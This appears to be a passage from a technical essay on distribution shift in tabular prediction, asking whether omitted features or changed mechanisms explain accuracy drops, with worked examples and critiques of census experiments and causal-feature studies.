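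An analyst who has some outcomes from the target population can check for this problem directly by comparing the two populations' outcome rates at each value of the new feature. Blaas and colleagues did this for age in a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings, after increasing the share of patients over 74 among the test cases from 25% to as much as 90%. The rates of heart conditions at each age stayed roughly constant, as expected, since the researchers chose cases by age alone. Adding age to the model did no harm overall, but its benefits were small and inconsistent. One possible reason is that a model could already predict 64% of the variation in age from the recordings, but Blaas and colleagues suspect the main reason is that the diseases affect the recordings much more than age affects the diseases.

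### The claim that informative features always help

Reddy and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in Proposition 4.3, that adding any informative covariate makes the conditional-shift term strictly smaller. They define an informative covariate as one that neither causes the outcome nor results from it, directly or indirectly, but still carries information about the outcome when the other features and the population are known. They repeat the claim in their conference slides, titled *When Shifts Happen*.

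The reversed column fits this definition. It records V, so it neither causes the outcome nor results from it, and within each population it provides 0.278 bits of information about the outcome. But adding it raises the conditional-shift term from 0 to 0.278 bits. Under the proposition, covariate shift should also strictly increase, and here it doesn't change.

Reddy and colleagues' proof uses the same identity as above, but also requires the feature to be more informative in the pooled data than within populations. They argue that conditioning on another variable usually reduces mutual information, unless that variable is a collider (a common effect of two others) or a consequence of one. The population label E is neither. However, this rule can fail. In the reversed-column case, E is also neither, yet conditioning on it raises the mutual information between Z and Y from 0 to 0.278 bits.

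Reddy and colleagues could reply that the reversed column lies outside their causal diagram, which lets populations differ only in the distribution of the hidden variable. Here they also differ in how that variable is recorded. Ruling out such recording differences would remove this counterexample but would not make the proposition true.

In the previous section's example, half of the group had jobs in both populations, although the mix of people with no qualification, a vocational qualification and a degree had changed. Suppose someone adds an accurate column that records only whether each person has a degree. Among people without a degree, the employment rate is 42.5% in the source and 30% in the target, because a larger share of them have no qualification in the target. The conditional-shift term rises from 0 to about 0.008 bits, even though the populations differ only in schooling.

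The increase is small, and it starts from a group in which the effects of schooling happened to cancel exactly. But a partial record can make the term larger even when the cancellation is not exact. If the graduate shares in the two populations were slightly different, the term would start slightly above zero and could still rise.

The proposition holds if we also assume that the outcome given X and the new feature Z is the same in both populations. If the outcome given X alone differs between them, adding Z then reduces the term from a positive value to zero. This is the stable-mechanism assumption with the recorded feature Z in place of the hidden variable U. In the example, a full schooling column satisfies it, but the graduate column and the reversed column do not. A feature that nearly satisfies it also helps, because the remaining term will be close to zero.

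Without this assumption, an analyst has to compare how informative the feature is in the pooled data with how informative it is within each population. The proposition's conclusion can still hold in some cases. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the conditional-shift term fell as they added more covariates that were effects of the hidden variable.

### Losing comparable cases

Even a measured fall in the term can be misleading, because more features make the populations easier to tell apart. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, describes a similar tradeoff in studies of treatments. Recording more patient characteristics makes it more plausible that the analyst has accounted for every relevant difference between the treated and the untreated, but it also makes treatment more predictable from those characteristics, so fewer treated patients have an untreated counterpart.

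D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that the overlap requirement becomes more demanding as the number of features grows. Their results are about treated and untreated groups but apply equally to a source and a target. They study strict overlap, which requires every case to have at least probability η of belonging to each group, given its features. For a fixed η, this limits the total information the features can carry about group membership. Each feature's contribution beyond the earlier ones is never negative, so the average contribution must shrink towards zero as features are added.

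Small differences add up quickly. If unrelated yes-or-no features are each "yes" for 60% of the source and 40% of the target, one feature identifies a person's population correctly 60% of the time. The best classifier is right about 85% of the time with 25 features and about 98% with 101. If η is 10%, six features already violate strict overlap, because a person who answers "yes" to all six has a 92% chance of coming from the source.

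A common response is trimming, or dropping the cases without a close enough counterpart. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases an analyst can keep is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. With 101 features and an η of 10%, the analyst can keep at most 20% of cases, and the actual share in this example is about 7%. They add that trimming generally changes the question, because the answer then applies only to the remaining cases.

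DISDE's weights have an effect similar to dropping cases. In the table of younger and older people, the conditional-shift term was 15 points. Suppose someone adds a column for the industry of a person's last job, and all the older people in the source worked in mining while all those in the target worked in government. The older people no longer have counterparts, so the shared distribution contains only the young. The three terms become −4, 10 and 24 points, and the conditional-shift term falls from 15 to 10 only because the comparison covers fewer people. The model still makes the same mistakes about the same people, and nobody has learned whether miners and civil servants have the same job prospects in both places.

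The information measure instead averages over everyone, and counts a person without a counterpart as contributing no shift. In the graduate example, suppose the new column is postcode instead of schooling, with 10% of values missing at random in each population. A postcode identifies a person's population, so knowing E adds nothing for the 90% who have one, and the term falls by nine-tenths, from 0.042 to 0.004 bits. DISDE would compare only the 10% without a postcode, whose employment rates still differ by 24 points, so its term would stay the same on average but become much noisier. If no postcodes were missing, the information term would be zero, while DISDE would have no shared distribution and, as Cai and colleagues say, would not be valid.

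An analyst can guard against this by recomputing the term with the old features, using only the cases that remain comparable under the new ones. In the mining example, this gives 10 points both before and after the new column is added, so the column explained nothing. Reporting how accurately the classifier separates the populations also helps, because a fall in the term is weaker evidence that the new features explain the shift when the classifier is nearly perfect.

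D'Amour and colleagues suggest changing the features instead of the sample, by removing information about group membership that is not needed to account for the outcome. For a predictive model, this would mean leaving out a postcode that identifies the state but does not help predict employment within it.

Adding features does not always destroy overlap. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the populations differ only in a hidden variable and overlap on that variable, they also overlap on any number of features that depend on it. In the graduate example, a graduate has a 70% chance of coming from the target and a non-graduate a 30% chance. If the populations differ only in their share of graduates, adding job titles, reading habits and other signs of schooling can never move a person's chance of coming from the target above 70% or below 30%.

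## Hidden variable or changed mechanism

If anything can count as a hidden variable, no evidence could refute the claim that one caused a shift. For example, using the name of the population as U makes any mechanism stable by construction. "Some variable was missing" is then true of every change in outcomes given the features, whether the change came from a new law, a new definition of a disease or a difference in schooling.

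Some published arguments come close to this. Reddy and colleagues treat the presence of several kinds of shift in their datasets as a sign of hidden confounding. For the food-stamp data, they suggest each state's economic policies as a possible confounder. They also argue that no finite set of recorded features can fully resolve the ambiguity that hidden confounders create. On that view, a shift that remains after new features are added only suggests that another feature is missing.

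### When the claim can fail

The claim that U explains the whole shift can be tested, and could prove false, when U is measurable, varies among individuals within each population, and takes overlapping values in both, as schooling does in the running example. If schooling explains the whole shift, then among people with the same recorded features, graduates must have the same employment rate in the source and the target, and so must non-graduates.

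U also cannot be the outcome in another form, because such a variable could meet all the other conditions. People's exact pay, for example, is measurable, varies within California and Puerto Rico, and overlaps between them. Adding it to the features would remove the shift completely, because it determines whether someone earns more than $50,000. But it would not explain why similar managers earn less in one place, and nobody could use it to predict income.

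A hidden variable and a changed mechanism can also each explain part of a shift. Without assuming a stable mechanism, the difference in outcome rates is

Q(y | x) − P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) · [Q(u | x) − P(u | x)] + Σᵤ Q(u | x) · [Q(y | x, u) − P(y | x, u)]

The first sum is the effect of the changed mix of people, and the second is the effect of changed outcomes among people with the same X and U. Suppose the graduate share rises from 30% to 70%, as before, but the employment rate in the target is also lower, at 70% instead of 80% for graduates and 10% instead of 20% for non-graduates. The group's overall employment rate then rises from 38% to 52%. The change in schooling adds 24 percentage points, and the lower employment rates within each schooling group subtract 10.

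Nobody can calculate this split without measuring U. Suppose employers hire everyone whose suitability for work is above some bar, and no dataset records suitability. If 38% of a group have jobs in the source and 62% in the target, the target's employers may have a lower bar (a changed mechanism), or its applicants may be more suitable (a shift in a hidden variable). Both would produce the same employment data.

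Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the same symbol for a hidden variable and a changed mechanism. They study when the results of an experiment in one population apply to another, and draw diagrams in which each variable depends on its recorded causes and unseen background factors. They add a special arrow to a variable if the populations might differ in the rule that produces it or in the distribution of its background factors. Leaving the arrow out is a substantive assumption that neither differs. An analyst could add the arrow to every variable to be cautious, but then nothing learned in one population would carry over to the other, as *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) also points out.

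In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the results in New York, where people's language skills are different. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, but the researchers have no record of it in either city. Language skill doesn't affect the response and is only a sign of age. The difference in language skill could mean that New Yorkers are older, or that they are the same age but learned the language earlier. Suppose the treatment raises recovery by 10 points in the young and 30 points in the old, and half of the people in Los Angeles are old. The average benefit there is 20 points. If 80% of New Yorkers are old, the benefit in New York is 26 points, but if the two cities have the same mix of ages, it is still 20. Pearl and Bareinboim show that researchers cannot tell from the recorded data which explanation is right, so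 they need knowledge from elsewhere to choose between them.

### Rival causes

**The unseen variable can be a rule or price level that affects everybody.** Reddy and colleagues note that states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. Suppose one state accepts households with incomes up to 130% of the poverty line, another accepts them up to 200%, and half of all eligible households enrol. Among households at 160%, none receive food stamps in the first state and half do in the second, even if the households are alike in every way.

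A fixed income threshold can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues used the same $50,000 line in California, Puerto Rico and South Dakota, despite considerable differences in their economies, job markets and living costs. Suppose two equally skilled managers each earn the equivalent of $60,000 at average national prices. One lives where prices are 10% above average and earns $66,000, while the other lives where they are 20% below average and earns $48,000. Only the first is above the line, and more information about the managers' skills would not explain why.

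An analyst who knows the rule can sometimes turn it into a variable that differs between individuals. A dataset could record whether each household is eligible under its own state's rule, instead of recording the state's income limit. Both states have eligible and ineligible households, so a model trained in one could learn how eligibility relates to enrolment. This works if eligible households enrol at similar rates in both states, including those at incomes that qualify in only one state. For the income task, dividing pay by local prices would remove the difference between the two managers, but the model would then predict purchasing power instead of dollars.

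**A changed definition or measurement.** Butler and colleagues describe how the clinical definition of sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. A patient with inflammation but healthy organs could count as a case under the old definition but not the new one. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. In both cases, the label can change without any difference in the patient.

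A change in how a feature is measured, by contrast, can fit the hidden-variable explanation. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on body mass index (BMI) measured in a clinic and then applied to self-reported values. If people understate their weight, those who report a BMI of 29 are heavier on average than those measured at 29 in a clinic. True BMI is then a hidden variable whose distribution given the recorded value has shifted. It varies between individuals, its ranges in the two settings overlap, and measuring it in both would remove the problem.

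**Changed behaviour.** Patients with the same records can have different outcomes than before because doctors now treat them differently. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 20% to 10%. If the share of patients who receive it rises from 20% to 90%, the death rate falls from 18% to 11%, and recording who got the drug would explain the whole change. If the share rises from 0% to 100%, the source data contains no treated patients, so a model can't learn the drug's effect from it. The same change in medical practice can look like a hidden variable or a new mechanism, depending on how many patients in the source data had already received the drug.

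**Selection into the data.** Butler and colleagues note that hospital patients are usually sicker than primary-care patients, partly because a general practitioner has already decided whom to refer. Suppose 10% of primary-care patients with a certain set of recorded features have a disease, and doctors refer 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. Then 8 of every 26 referred patients, or 31%, have the disease. A model trained at the hospital would overestimate the risk in primary care about threefold, even though the disease develops the same way in both settings.

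Recording the symptom that the doctors notice but don't write down would solve the problem if their referrals depend only on that symptom and the recorded features, but not if they also depend on a test that nearly settles the diagnosis. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* distinguishes selection from other population differences by the direction of the arrows in its diagrams. Arrows run to selection from the characteristics that affect who enters the sample, while other differences between populations are drawn as arrows pointing to the variables that differ.

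### One observation per population

Rules, price levels and official definitions are usually domain-level variables. In training data from a single state, such a variable has the same value in every row, so a model cannot learn its effect.

Suppose U is a state's income limit for food stamps, as a percentage of the poverty line, and a linear model predicts enrolment for some type of household as a + cU. If every household in the source state has U = 130, the data can determine only the sum a + 130c. If that sum is 0.30, then a = 0.30 with c = 0 and a = −0.35 with c = 0.005 fit the data equally well. In a state with a limit of 200, the first version predicts an enrolment rate of 30% and the second 65%. More households from the source state would not help to choose between them.

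Adding states helps, but k states provide only k observations of any state-level variable. Liu and colleagues' income dataset has about 1.6 million people but only 51 populations. With two populations, any variable that differs between them can account for the whole difference in average outcomes, so average temperature would fit as well as the cost of living. A constant and k − 1 state-level columns can fit k averages exactly, unless some columns are redundant. A good fit to a few states is therefore weak evidence that an analyst has found the right variable.

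Comparisons within one state avoid differences in state rules, but they need careful design. Liu and colleagues trained an income model mostly on younger Californians and tested it mostly on older ones. They found that outcome-conditional shift contributed nothing to the loss of accuracy, and took this to confirm that unobserved economic factors are fairly constant within a state. But they created the shift by sampling on age, one of the model's features. As in the similar test by Cai and colleagues, this should produce only covariate shift, however much the unobserved factors vary. Comparing two counties, or the years before and after a state changed its rules, would be more informative.

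Knowledge from outside the dataset can also help, which is why *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) considers giving a language model information about each population. But that knowledge has to include how the hidden variable affects the outcome, which can't be learned from the source data.

### How strong a hidden variable has to be

Even before anyone measures a hidden variable everywhere, it is possible to ask whether it could be strong enough to explain the shift. The answer depends on how much the outcome rate varies with U and how much the distribution of U changes. A standard measure of that change is the total variation distance:

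d = ½ Σᵤ |Q(u | x) − P(u | x)|

This is the share of people whose value of U would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. In the graduate example it is 0.4, because 40% of the source group would have to become graduates to match the target.

With a stable mechanism, the difference in outcome rates is just the first sum in the split above, Σᵤ P(y | x, u) · [Q(u | x) − P(u | x)]. Some values of U are more common in the target, and their gains add up to d. Other values are less common, and their losses also add up to d, because each distribution has a total of 1. The sum therefore equals d · (G − L), where G is the average outcome rate among the values that gained, weighted by their gains, and L is the corresponding average among those that lost. Both averages lie between the lowest and highest outcome rates for any value of U, so

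|Q(y | x) − P(y | x)| ≤ [maxᵤ P(y | x, u) − minᵤ P(y | x, u)] · d

The expression in square brackets is the range of the outcome rate over U. In the graduate example, the range is 0.6 and d is 0.4, so the bound is 0.24, which equals the observed change. The two are always equal when U has only two values and the mechanism is stable. With more values, the change can be smaller than the bound. In the earlier example with three levels of schooling, the range and distance were also 0.6 and 0.4, but the effects cancelled and the employment rate did not change.

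The bound also gives the minimum change in a hidden variable's distribution needed to explain a shift. If the 24-point change comes from a hidden variable U whose range is 0.3, the distribution of U must change by a distance of at least 0.24/0.3 = 0.8. If U has two values, the share of the group with one of them might rise from 10% to 90%. Anyone who knew a person's value of U could then guess which population they came from with 90% accuracy, given equal numbers from each. A weak variable can therefore explain a large shift only if it nearly separates the populations, which makes it almost a domain-level variable. A variable whose range is below 0.24 cannot explain the shift alone, however much its distribution changes.

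Epidemiologists used similar reasoning in the debate over smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a person's genes might cause both smoking and lung cancer. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) recounts how Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by asking how strong such a common cause would have to be. In one large study, smokers were 10.7 times as likely as nonsmokers to die of lung cancer. If smoking had no effect and the gene had two forms, the harmful form would have to be at least 10.7 times as common among smokers and make lung cancer at least 10.7 times as likely. Ding and VanderWeele credit this approach with settling the question.

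They derive similar conditions for differences in risk. For a hidden variable with two values, the observed difference is the variable's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in its prevalence between the groups. Both factors must therefore be at least as large as the observed difference, and the larger must be at least the square root of that difference, or 0.49 for a difference of 0.24. Their conditions weaken when the variable has more values, because they measure its shift by the largest change in the probability of any single value. The bound above uses total variation distance, which adds up the changes across all values, so it does not depend on how many there are.

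A hidden variable can pass all three of those tests and still be unable to produce the whole change. For example, a variable with a range of 0.5 and a distance of 0.3 passes them for a 24-point change, but can produce at most 15 points. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) makes the same point for ratios, and its results apply to hidden variables of any kind, including those with more than two values.

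The bound can rule out a particular candidate but not hidden variables in general, because several weak variables acting together may have a much larger range than any one of them. A few people with extreme outcomes can also make a variable's range large, so it may pass this test and still explain very little.

### Tests that separate the explanations

The most direct test is to measure the candidate variable in both populations and re-estimate the conditional-shift term on the same comparable cases. If the term falls close to zero, the variable accounts for the measured shift between these two populations. But the variable may only be a proxy for the real cause, and its relationship to that cause could differ in a third population. Liu and colleagues say only that English proficiency "may be one cause" of the shift between California and Puerto Rico.

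The variable may still be the right one even if the term stays large. Suppose schooling explains the entire 24-point change in the running example, but 20% of the entries in the new column are wrong in each population. Among people recorded as graduates, the employment rate is 58% in the source and 74% in the target. Among those recorded as non-graduates, it is 26% and 42%. A 16-point difference remains in both groups, which an analyst could easily mistake for a changed mechanism.

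An analyst can also check how the variable behaves within each population. If schooling varies among otherwise similar people in the source, the analyst can estimate its effect there and combine that estimate with the target's graduate share to predict the target's employment rate. In the running example, the prediction is 62%. If the actual rate is 52%, schooling leaves a 10-point difference unexplained.

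This check cannot show that schooling will have the same effect in the target. Where 70% of applicants have degrees, employers might require a degree for jobs that non-graduates do elsewhere. The larger share of graduates would then change the mechanism. If the candidate variable does not vary within the source, the analyst cannot estimate its effect from the source data, even though it may have one.

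To test the mechanism itself, an analyst can collect outcomes for a small sample from the target in which everyone has the same values of X and U, such as graduates of the same age, sex and place of birth. If 80% of these graduates have jobs in the source, about 80% should have jobs in the target if the mechanism is stable. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 250 people. Sampling that many is practical for one group but not for every combination of features, so a match in the sampled groups leaves the others untested.

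A clear mismatch shows that the outcome given X and U has changed, but not why. The cause could be a local rule, different behaviour, selection or another hidden variable. A changed definition is easier to isolate. For example, clinicians can apply the old and new definitions of sepsis to the same patient records, so any disagreement must come from the definitions. The records must contain the measurements needed for both, and older records may not.

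## Census experiments that put an omitted feature back

Two experiments with US census data compared a model's performance before and after adding a missing feature. Cai and colleagues withheld education from an employment model's inputs and then restored it, while Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to an income dataset that lacked it. Accuracy in the target rose by nine points in one experiment and eight in the other, but neither result shows how much of the original shift the feature explains.

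### Hiding education from an employment model

Cai and colleagues used census records from 2018 to predict whether a person has a job. They trained a model in West Virginia and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. They constructed the shift by deliberately leaving education out of the model's features, although the records include it. They therefore knew in advance which variable was missing, that it affects employment, and that its distribution differs between the two states. They then considered what an analyst who knew none of this would see.

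The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop, or about three-quarters, to outcome-conditional shift, meaning that the model made more mistakes about people with the same recorded features. The standard error of that estimate was about one point. DISDE attributed only 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two changes in the mix of people.

Cai and colleagues then added education back as three yes-or-no columns, for finishing high school, college and a postgraduate degree. They retrained the model on data from West Virginia, still without any Maryland outcomes, and its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

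This shows that a large conditional-shift term can appear between two real states when one ordinary column is hidden, and that restoring the column can recover the lost accuracy. But it can't show how often omitted features cause shifts in practice. It also skips what is probably the hardest step, working out what is missing. Cai and colleagues suggest that analysts could use their knowledge of the subject to think of education, but here the researchers already knew that education was the missing column.

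Education may not account for the whole 6.3 points either. The omission was artificial, but the data were real, and West Virginia and Maryland also have different job markets. Repeating the decomposition with education included would show how much shift remains, but the published decomposition covers only the original model.

The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether adding education removed the drop between states, because education also helps predict employment within each state. To tell, we would need to compare the new model's accuracy in Maryland with its accuracy in West Virginia, and Cai and colleagues say only that it performs well in both. The drop disappeared if the new model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, but five of the original nine points remained if education raised its accuracy there to 75%.

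The model was also simple. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each limited here to at most two successive splits. A strong new feature might improve such a model for reasons that have little to do with the shift.

Even when researchers know which variable has shifted, adding it doesn't always help much, as Blaas and colleagues found with age and heart recordings.

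### Adding English proficiency to an income model

Liu and colleagues started with a natural shift, the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico. They looked for a missing feature as follows:

1. They fitted one income model to Californian outcomes and another to Puerto Rican outcomes, giving most weight to the kinds of people found in both places.
2. They used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models disagreed most. With gradient-boosted trees as the income models, these were college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 50 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.
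3. They considered what might set these people apart. Such jobs typically need communication skills, language barriers could affect pay, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish.

The American Community Survey records English proficiency, but the income dataset does not include it, so researchers added that column from the survey. The model's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, while its accuracy in California barely changed.

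The paper reports that the drop in accuracy between the two places shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but the accuracies in its charts give drops of 9.6 and 1.8.

| Features | California | Puerto Rico | Plotted drop | Stated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 71.8% | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| With English | 81.5% | 79.7% | 1.8 | 2.1 |

By either set of figures, adding English removed about four-fifths of the drop. The researchers had 4,000 Puerto Rican records. If they tested on all of them, the margin of error on each Puerto Rican accuracy would be about ±1.3 points. The mismatch is smaller than that, and the gain in accuracy is much larger. These figures come from the 2023 conference paper. The researchers have since revised the preprint, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), several times, most recently in August 2025.

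The conditional-shift term was 89% of the original drop, or about 9 points. Liu and colleagues say that adding English as a feature reduced this term substantially, but they show its new value only as a bar in a chart. The total drop was then about 2 points, so the remaining term is probably small, although a favourable change in the mix of people could be offsetting a larger one.

This result is in one respect easier to interpret than the education result, because adding English raised accuracy in California by only 0.1 points. The gain in Puerto Rico therefore can't be explained by English improving predictions equally everywhere.

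A column that barely improves accuracy in the source can improve it much more in the target. Suppose adding a column for English proficiency corrects the prediction for one in ten workers with limited English. If these workers make up 5% of the source and 80% of the target, accuracy rises by half a percentage point in the source and 8 points in the target.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 22 algorithms, including logistic regression, neural networks, tree ensembles and methods designed for robustness or fairness, and tried 200 settings for each. Adding English proficiency significantly improved performance in Puerto Rico for all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one type of model. But every algorithm used the same survey and the same new column, so the 22 results aren't independent confirmations. If English proficiency is only a sign of living in Puerto Rico, all 22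 could improve by using it to identify location, even if it doesn't explain the difference in outcomes.

### The same column in South Dakota

The researchers also tested models trained in California on people in South Dakota. Accuracy fell substantially too, but their case study breaks down only the drop in Puerto Rico, so it is unclear how much of the South Dakota drop came from a change in outcomes given the features.

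Adding English made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that a feature may work for one target but not another, and that analysts should choose features with a particular target in mind.

This null result is consistent with the language explanation for Puerto Rico, because nearly everyone in South Dakota speaks English and there was little reason to expect a language barrier to lower incomes there. But it does show that adding English proficiency won't repair California-trained models everywhere. It also suggests that something other than language reduced accuracy in South Dakota, which could be a different mix of people or the differences in job markets and living costs described earlier.

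Those differences make the Puerto Rican result harder to interpret. If local pay and prices cause the Californian model to fail in South Dakota, they should also cause some of its failures in Puerto Rico, and a measure of language skill should not fix those. Yet adding English removed most of the drop. Language may be the main difference in Puerto Rico, but the English column could also be a proxy for the local economy, because limited English is a strong sign that someone lives in Puerto Rico and not in California.

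### Language or location

Liu and colleagues present their case study as a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis. They suggest, without testing it directly, that people with the same features and the same English proficiency have similar outcomes in both places. Namkoong, one of the coauthors, is more definite in a later talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, where he attributes both the Maryland and the Puerto Rican shifts to a missing covariate. He and his colleagues had removed the Maryland covariate themselves, but they hypothesized that language explained the Puerto Rican shift after seeing where the model failed.

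Choosing the feature this way makes the result less convincing. The researchers used Puerto Rican outcomes to find the problem, thought of a feature that might explain it, and then tested that feature in Puerto Rico. The feature didn't help in South Dakota, the only target in the case study that hadn't led them to choose it.

The language explanation also doesn't fully fit the people for whom the two models disagreed most. With gradient-boosted trees, these people were women in certain professions, but a language barrier would presumably affect men in those professions too. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search with neural networks, they found college-educated women aged 39 or over who worked more than about 35 hours a week, in any occupation. An analyst who started from that description might have looked for a variable related to women's careers instead.

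Another problem is that limited English may reduce pay much less in Puerto Rico than in California, which would violate the stable-mechanism assumption. A manager who speaks only Spanish may struggle to find a well-paid job in Los Angeles, but in San Juan most colleagues and customers speak Spanish. If the relevant feature is instead whether someone speaks the language local employers use, most Puerto Ricans do, so it could not explain why they earn less than similar Californians.

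The column could still improve the model's predictions. Suppose people with limited English in California rarely earn more than $50,000. A model trained there will predict low incomes for most Puerto Ricans, and will usually be right, because about 89% of them earn less than that, whether or not their English is the reason. Other features that make the model predict fewer high incomes in Puerto Rico could improve its predictions too.

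Even with English included, the model made about 1.8 times as many mistakes as a rule that predicts a low income for every Puerto Rican. Without English, it made 2.6 times as many. Income is easier to predict in Puerto Rico because so few people there are above the threshold, so accuracy nearly equal to California's doesn't mean the model works well there.

The conditional-shift term could also fall to zero without language explaining the shift. Take a group of workers who are alike in every originally recorded feature, with these invented figures:

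| | Share in California | Above $50,000 in California | Share in Puerto Rico | Above $50,000 in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good English | 80% | 60% | 20% | 35% |
| Limited English | 20% | 45% | 80% | 20% |

Without the English column, a model trained in California predicts that everyone in the group earns more than $50,000. It is right for 57% of them in California and 23% in Puerto Rico, so the conditional-shift term is 34 points. With the column, it predicts this only for people with good English, and its accuracy rises to 59% in California and 71% in Puerto Rico.

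DISDE would now compare an even mix of people with good and limited English. The model's error rate is 25 points higher in Puerto Rico for people with good English. It is 25 points lower for people with limited English, because the model predicts a low income for them and is correct more often in Puerto Rico. The two changes cancel, so the conditional-shift term is zero. Adding the column has improved the model's predictions, but the relationship between features and income is still not stable, because workers in Puerto Rico are 25 points less likely to earn more than $50,000 at each level of English.

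### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful re-analysis would compare incomes directly rather than a model's errors. If language explains the shift, Californians and Puerto Ricans with the same features and the same level of English should be equally likely to earn more than $50,000. People who speak English well are the most informative cases, because a language barrier can't explain low pay among them. If managers with good English are much less likely to earn that much in Puerto Rico than in California, something other than language must account for most of the difference.

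As in the earlier check with schooling, an analyst could also use earnings in California to predict the share of Puerto Ricans who earn more than $50,000, given Puerto Rico's mix of English proficiency and the other features. If the prediction is close to the actual 11%, English and the other features together can account for the low incomes. If it is 25%, it is more than twice the actual share, and the model is still missing something important. The comparison would have to leave out Puerto Ricans with no close counterparts in California.

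The main rival explanation is differences in local prices, which the analyst could test by replacing the fixed $50,000 threshold with amounts that have the same purchasing power in each place. If the original model's conditional-shift term then shrinks without the English column, prices explain part of the shift. If adding English still reduces what remains, that would be evidence that language, or something closely related to it, also plays a part.

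A placebo feature could show whether English proficiency helps the model only because it identifies Puerto Ricans. One candidate is whether someone speaks Spanish at home, which differs sharply between the two places but should not create a language barrier for people who also speak good English. If adding this feature improves the model as much as adding English proficiency does, the gain from English proficiency is weak evidence that a lack of English lowers pay.

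After adding English, as with any new feature, the analyst should also recompute the original conditional-shift term using only the people who are still comparable.

Finally, an analyst could test the language explanation on states that played no part in choosing the feature, since Liu and colleagues have income data for 51 populations. Before looking at any outcomes, the analyst could rank the targets by how much their English proficiency differs from California's among people with otherwise similar features. If language is the cause, adding English proficiency to the features should reduce the conditional-shift term most where that difference is largest, including in places whose pay and prices are closer to California's than Puerto Rico's are.

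## Evidence across many datasets and feature sets

In each census experiment, the researchers chose the added column for a particular reason. Other researchers have compared smaller and larger feature sets across many tasks without first looking for a variable that might be missing.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most come from TableShift, a public benchmark whose datasets each contain several distinct populations, such as people of different races in the diabetes task.

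Nastl and Hardt wanted to test a common view that causal relationships stay the same from place to place. If so, a model that uses only causes of the outcome should hold up better in a new population. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to build three feature sets, each of which contains the one before:

- **Causal features** almost certainly affect the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to affect them. For diabetes, these are sex, education, former smoking and marital status.
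- **Arguably causal features** also include those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the influence might run both ways. Obesity can lead to diabetes, for instance, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
- **All features** include everything else in the dataset, such as high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause.

The diabetes sets have 4, 17 and 25 features. For predicting deaths in hospital, the sets have 5, 1,445 and 7,491.

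Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. In all 16 tasks, allowing for margins of error, the full feature set gave the best accuracy in both the source and target domains, and the arguably causal features did at least as well as the causal ones.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Hardly any did significantly better than the full set, and the few that did all came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those subsets all lacked the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for why leaving it out helped, even though the skill a question tests clearly affects whether a student gets it right.

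### Better accuracy without a smaller shift

These results are about accuracy, but a new feature can improve accuracy in the target while making outcome-conditional shift worse. Suppose half of the people in each population have an outcome, and an analyst adds a yes-or-no feature that splits each population in half. Among people with a "yes", 90% have the outcome in the source and 70% in the target. Among people with a "no", 10% have it in the source and 30% in the target.

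Without the feature, any guess is right half the time in both populations, and the conditional-shift term is zero. With the feature, the model is right 90% of the time in the source and 70% in the target. Adding the feature therefore raises accuracy in the target by 20 points, but it also raises the conditional-shift term from 0 to 20 points.

In this example, the same rule is best in both populations, because predicting the outcome for people with a "yes" makes sense at both 70% and 90%. Nastl and Hardt suggest a similar reason for their finding. If populations differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier for one is the best for all, so an analyst should use every available feature to approximate it as well as possible. This explanation involves no hidden variable and no outcome-conditional shift.

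The drop in accuracy from source to target bears more directly on the question. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features alone. But in 7 tasks, models with only causal features often did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. The drop for such a model depends only on how common that outcome is in the source and the target. If 75% of people in the source and 65% in the target are free of a disease, a model that predicts "no disease" for everyone loses 10 points. Almost any useful feature would change that drop, whether or not it was related to a hidden variable.

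In 15 of the 16 tasks, using all features instead of only the arguably causal ones made no detectable difference to the drop in performance from source to target. The extra features helped roughly equally in both, as we would expect if they are informative everywhere, although the margins of error could hide small differences. If they mainly stood in for hidden variables that shifted, they should have helped more in the target, as English proficiency did in Puerto Rico.

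Five of the tasks had features that are probably effects of the outcome. On their own, these features predicted no better in the source than always guessing the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target. Yet adding them to the causal features improved target accuracy in all five tasks. One such feature is the number of weeks a person worked in the past year, which Nastl and Hardt regard as a result of unemployment. It can help a model identify unemployed people in any state, but it doesn't explain why similar people are more often unemployed in one state than in another.

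### Confounding as the proposed explanation

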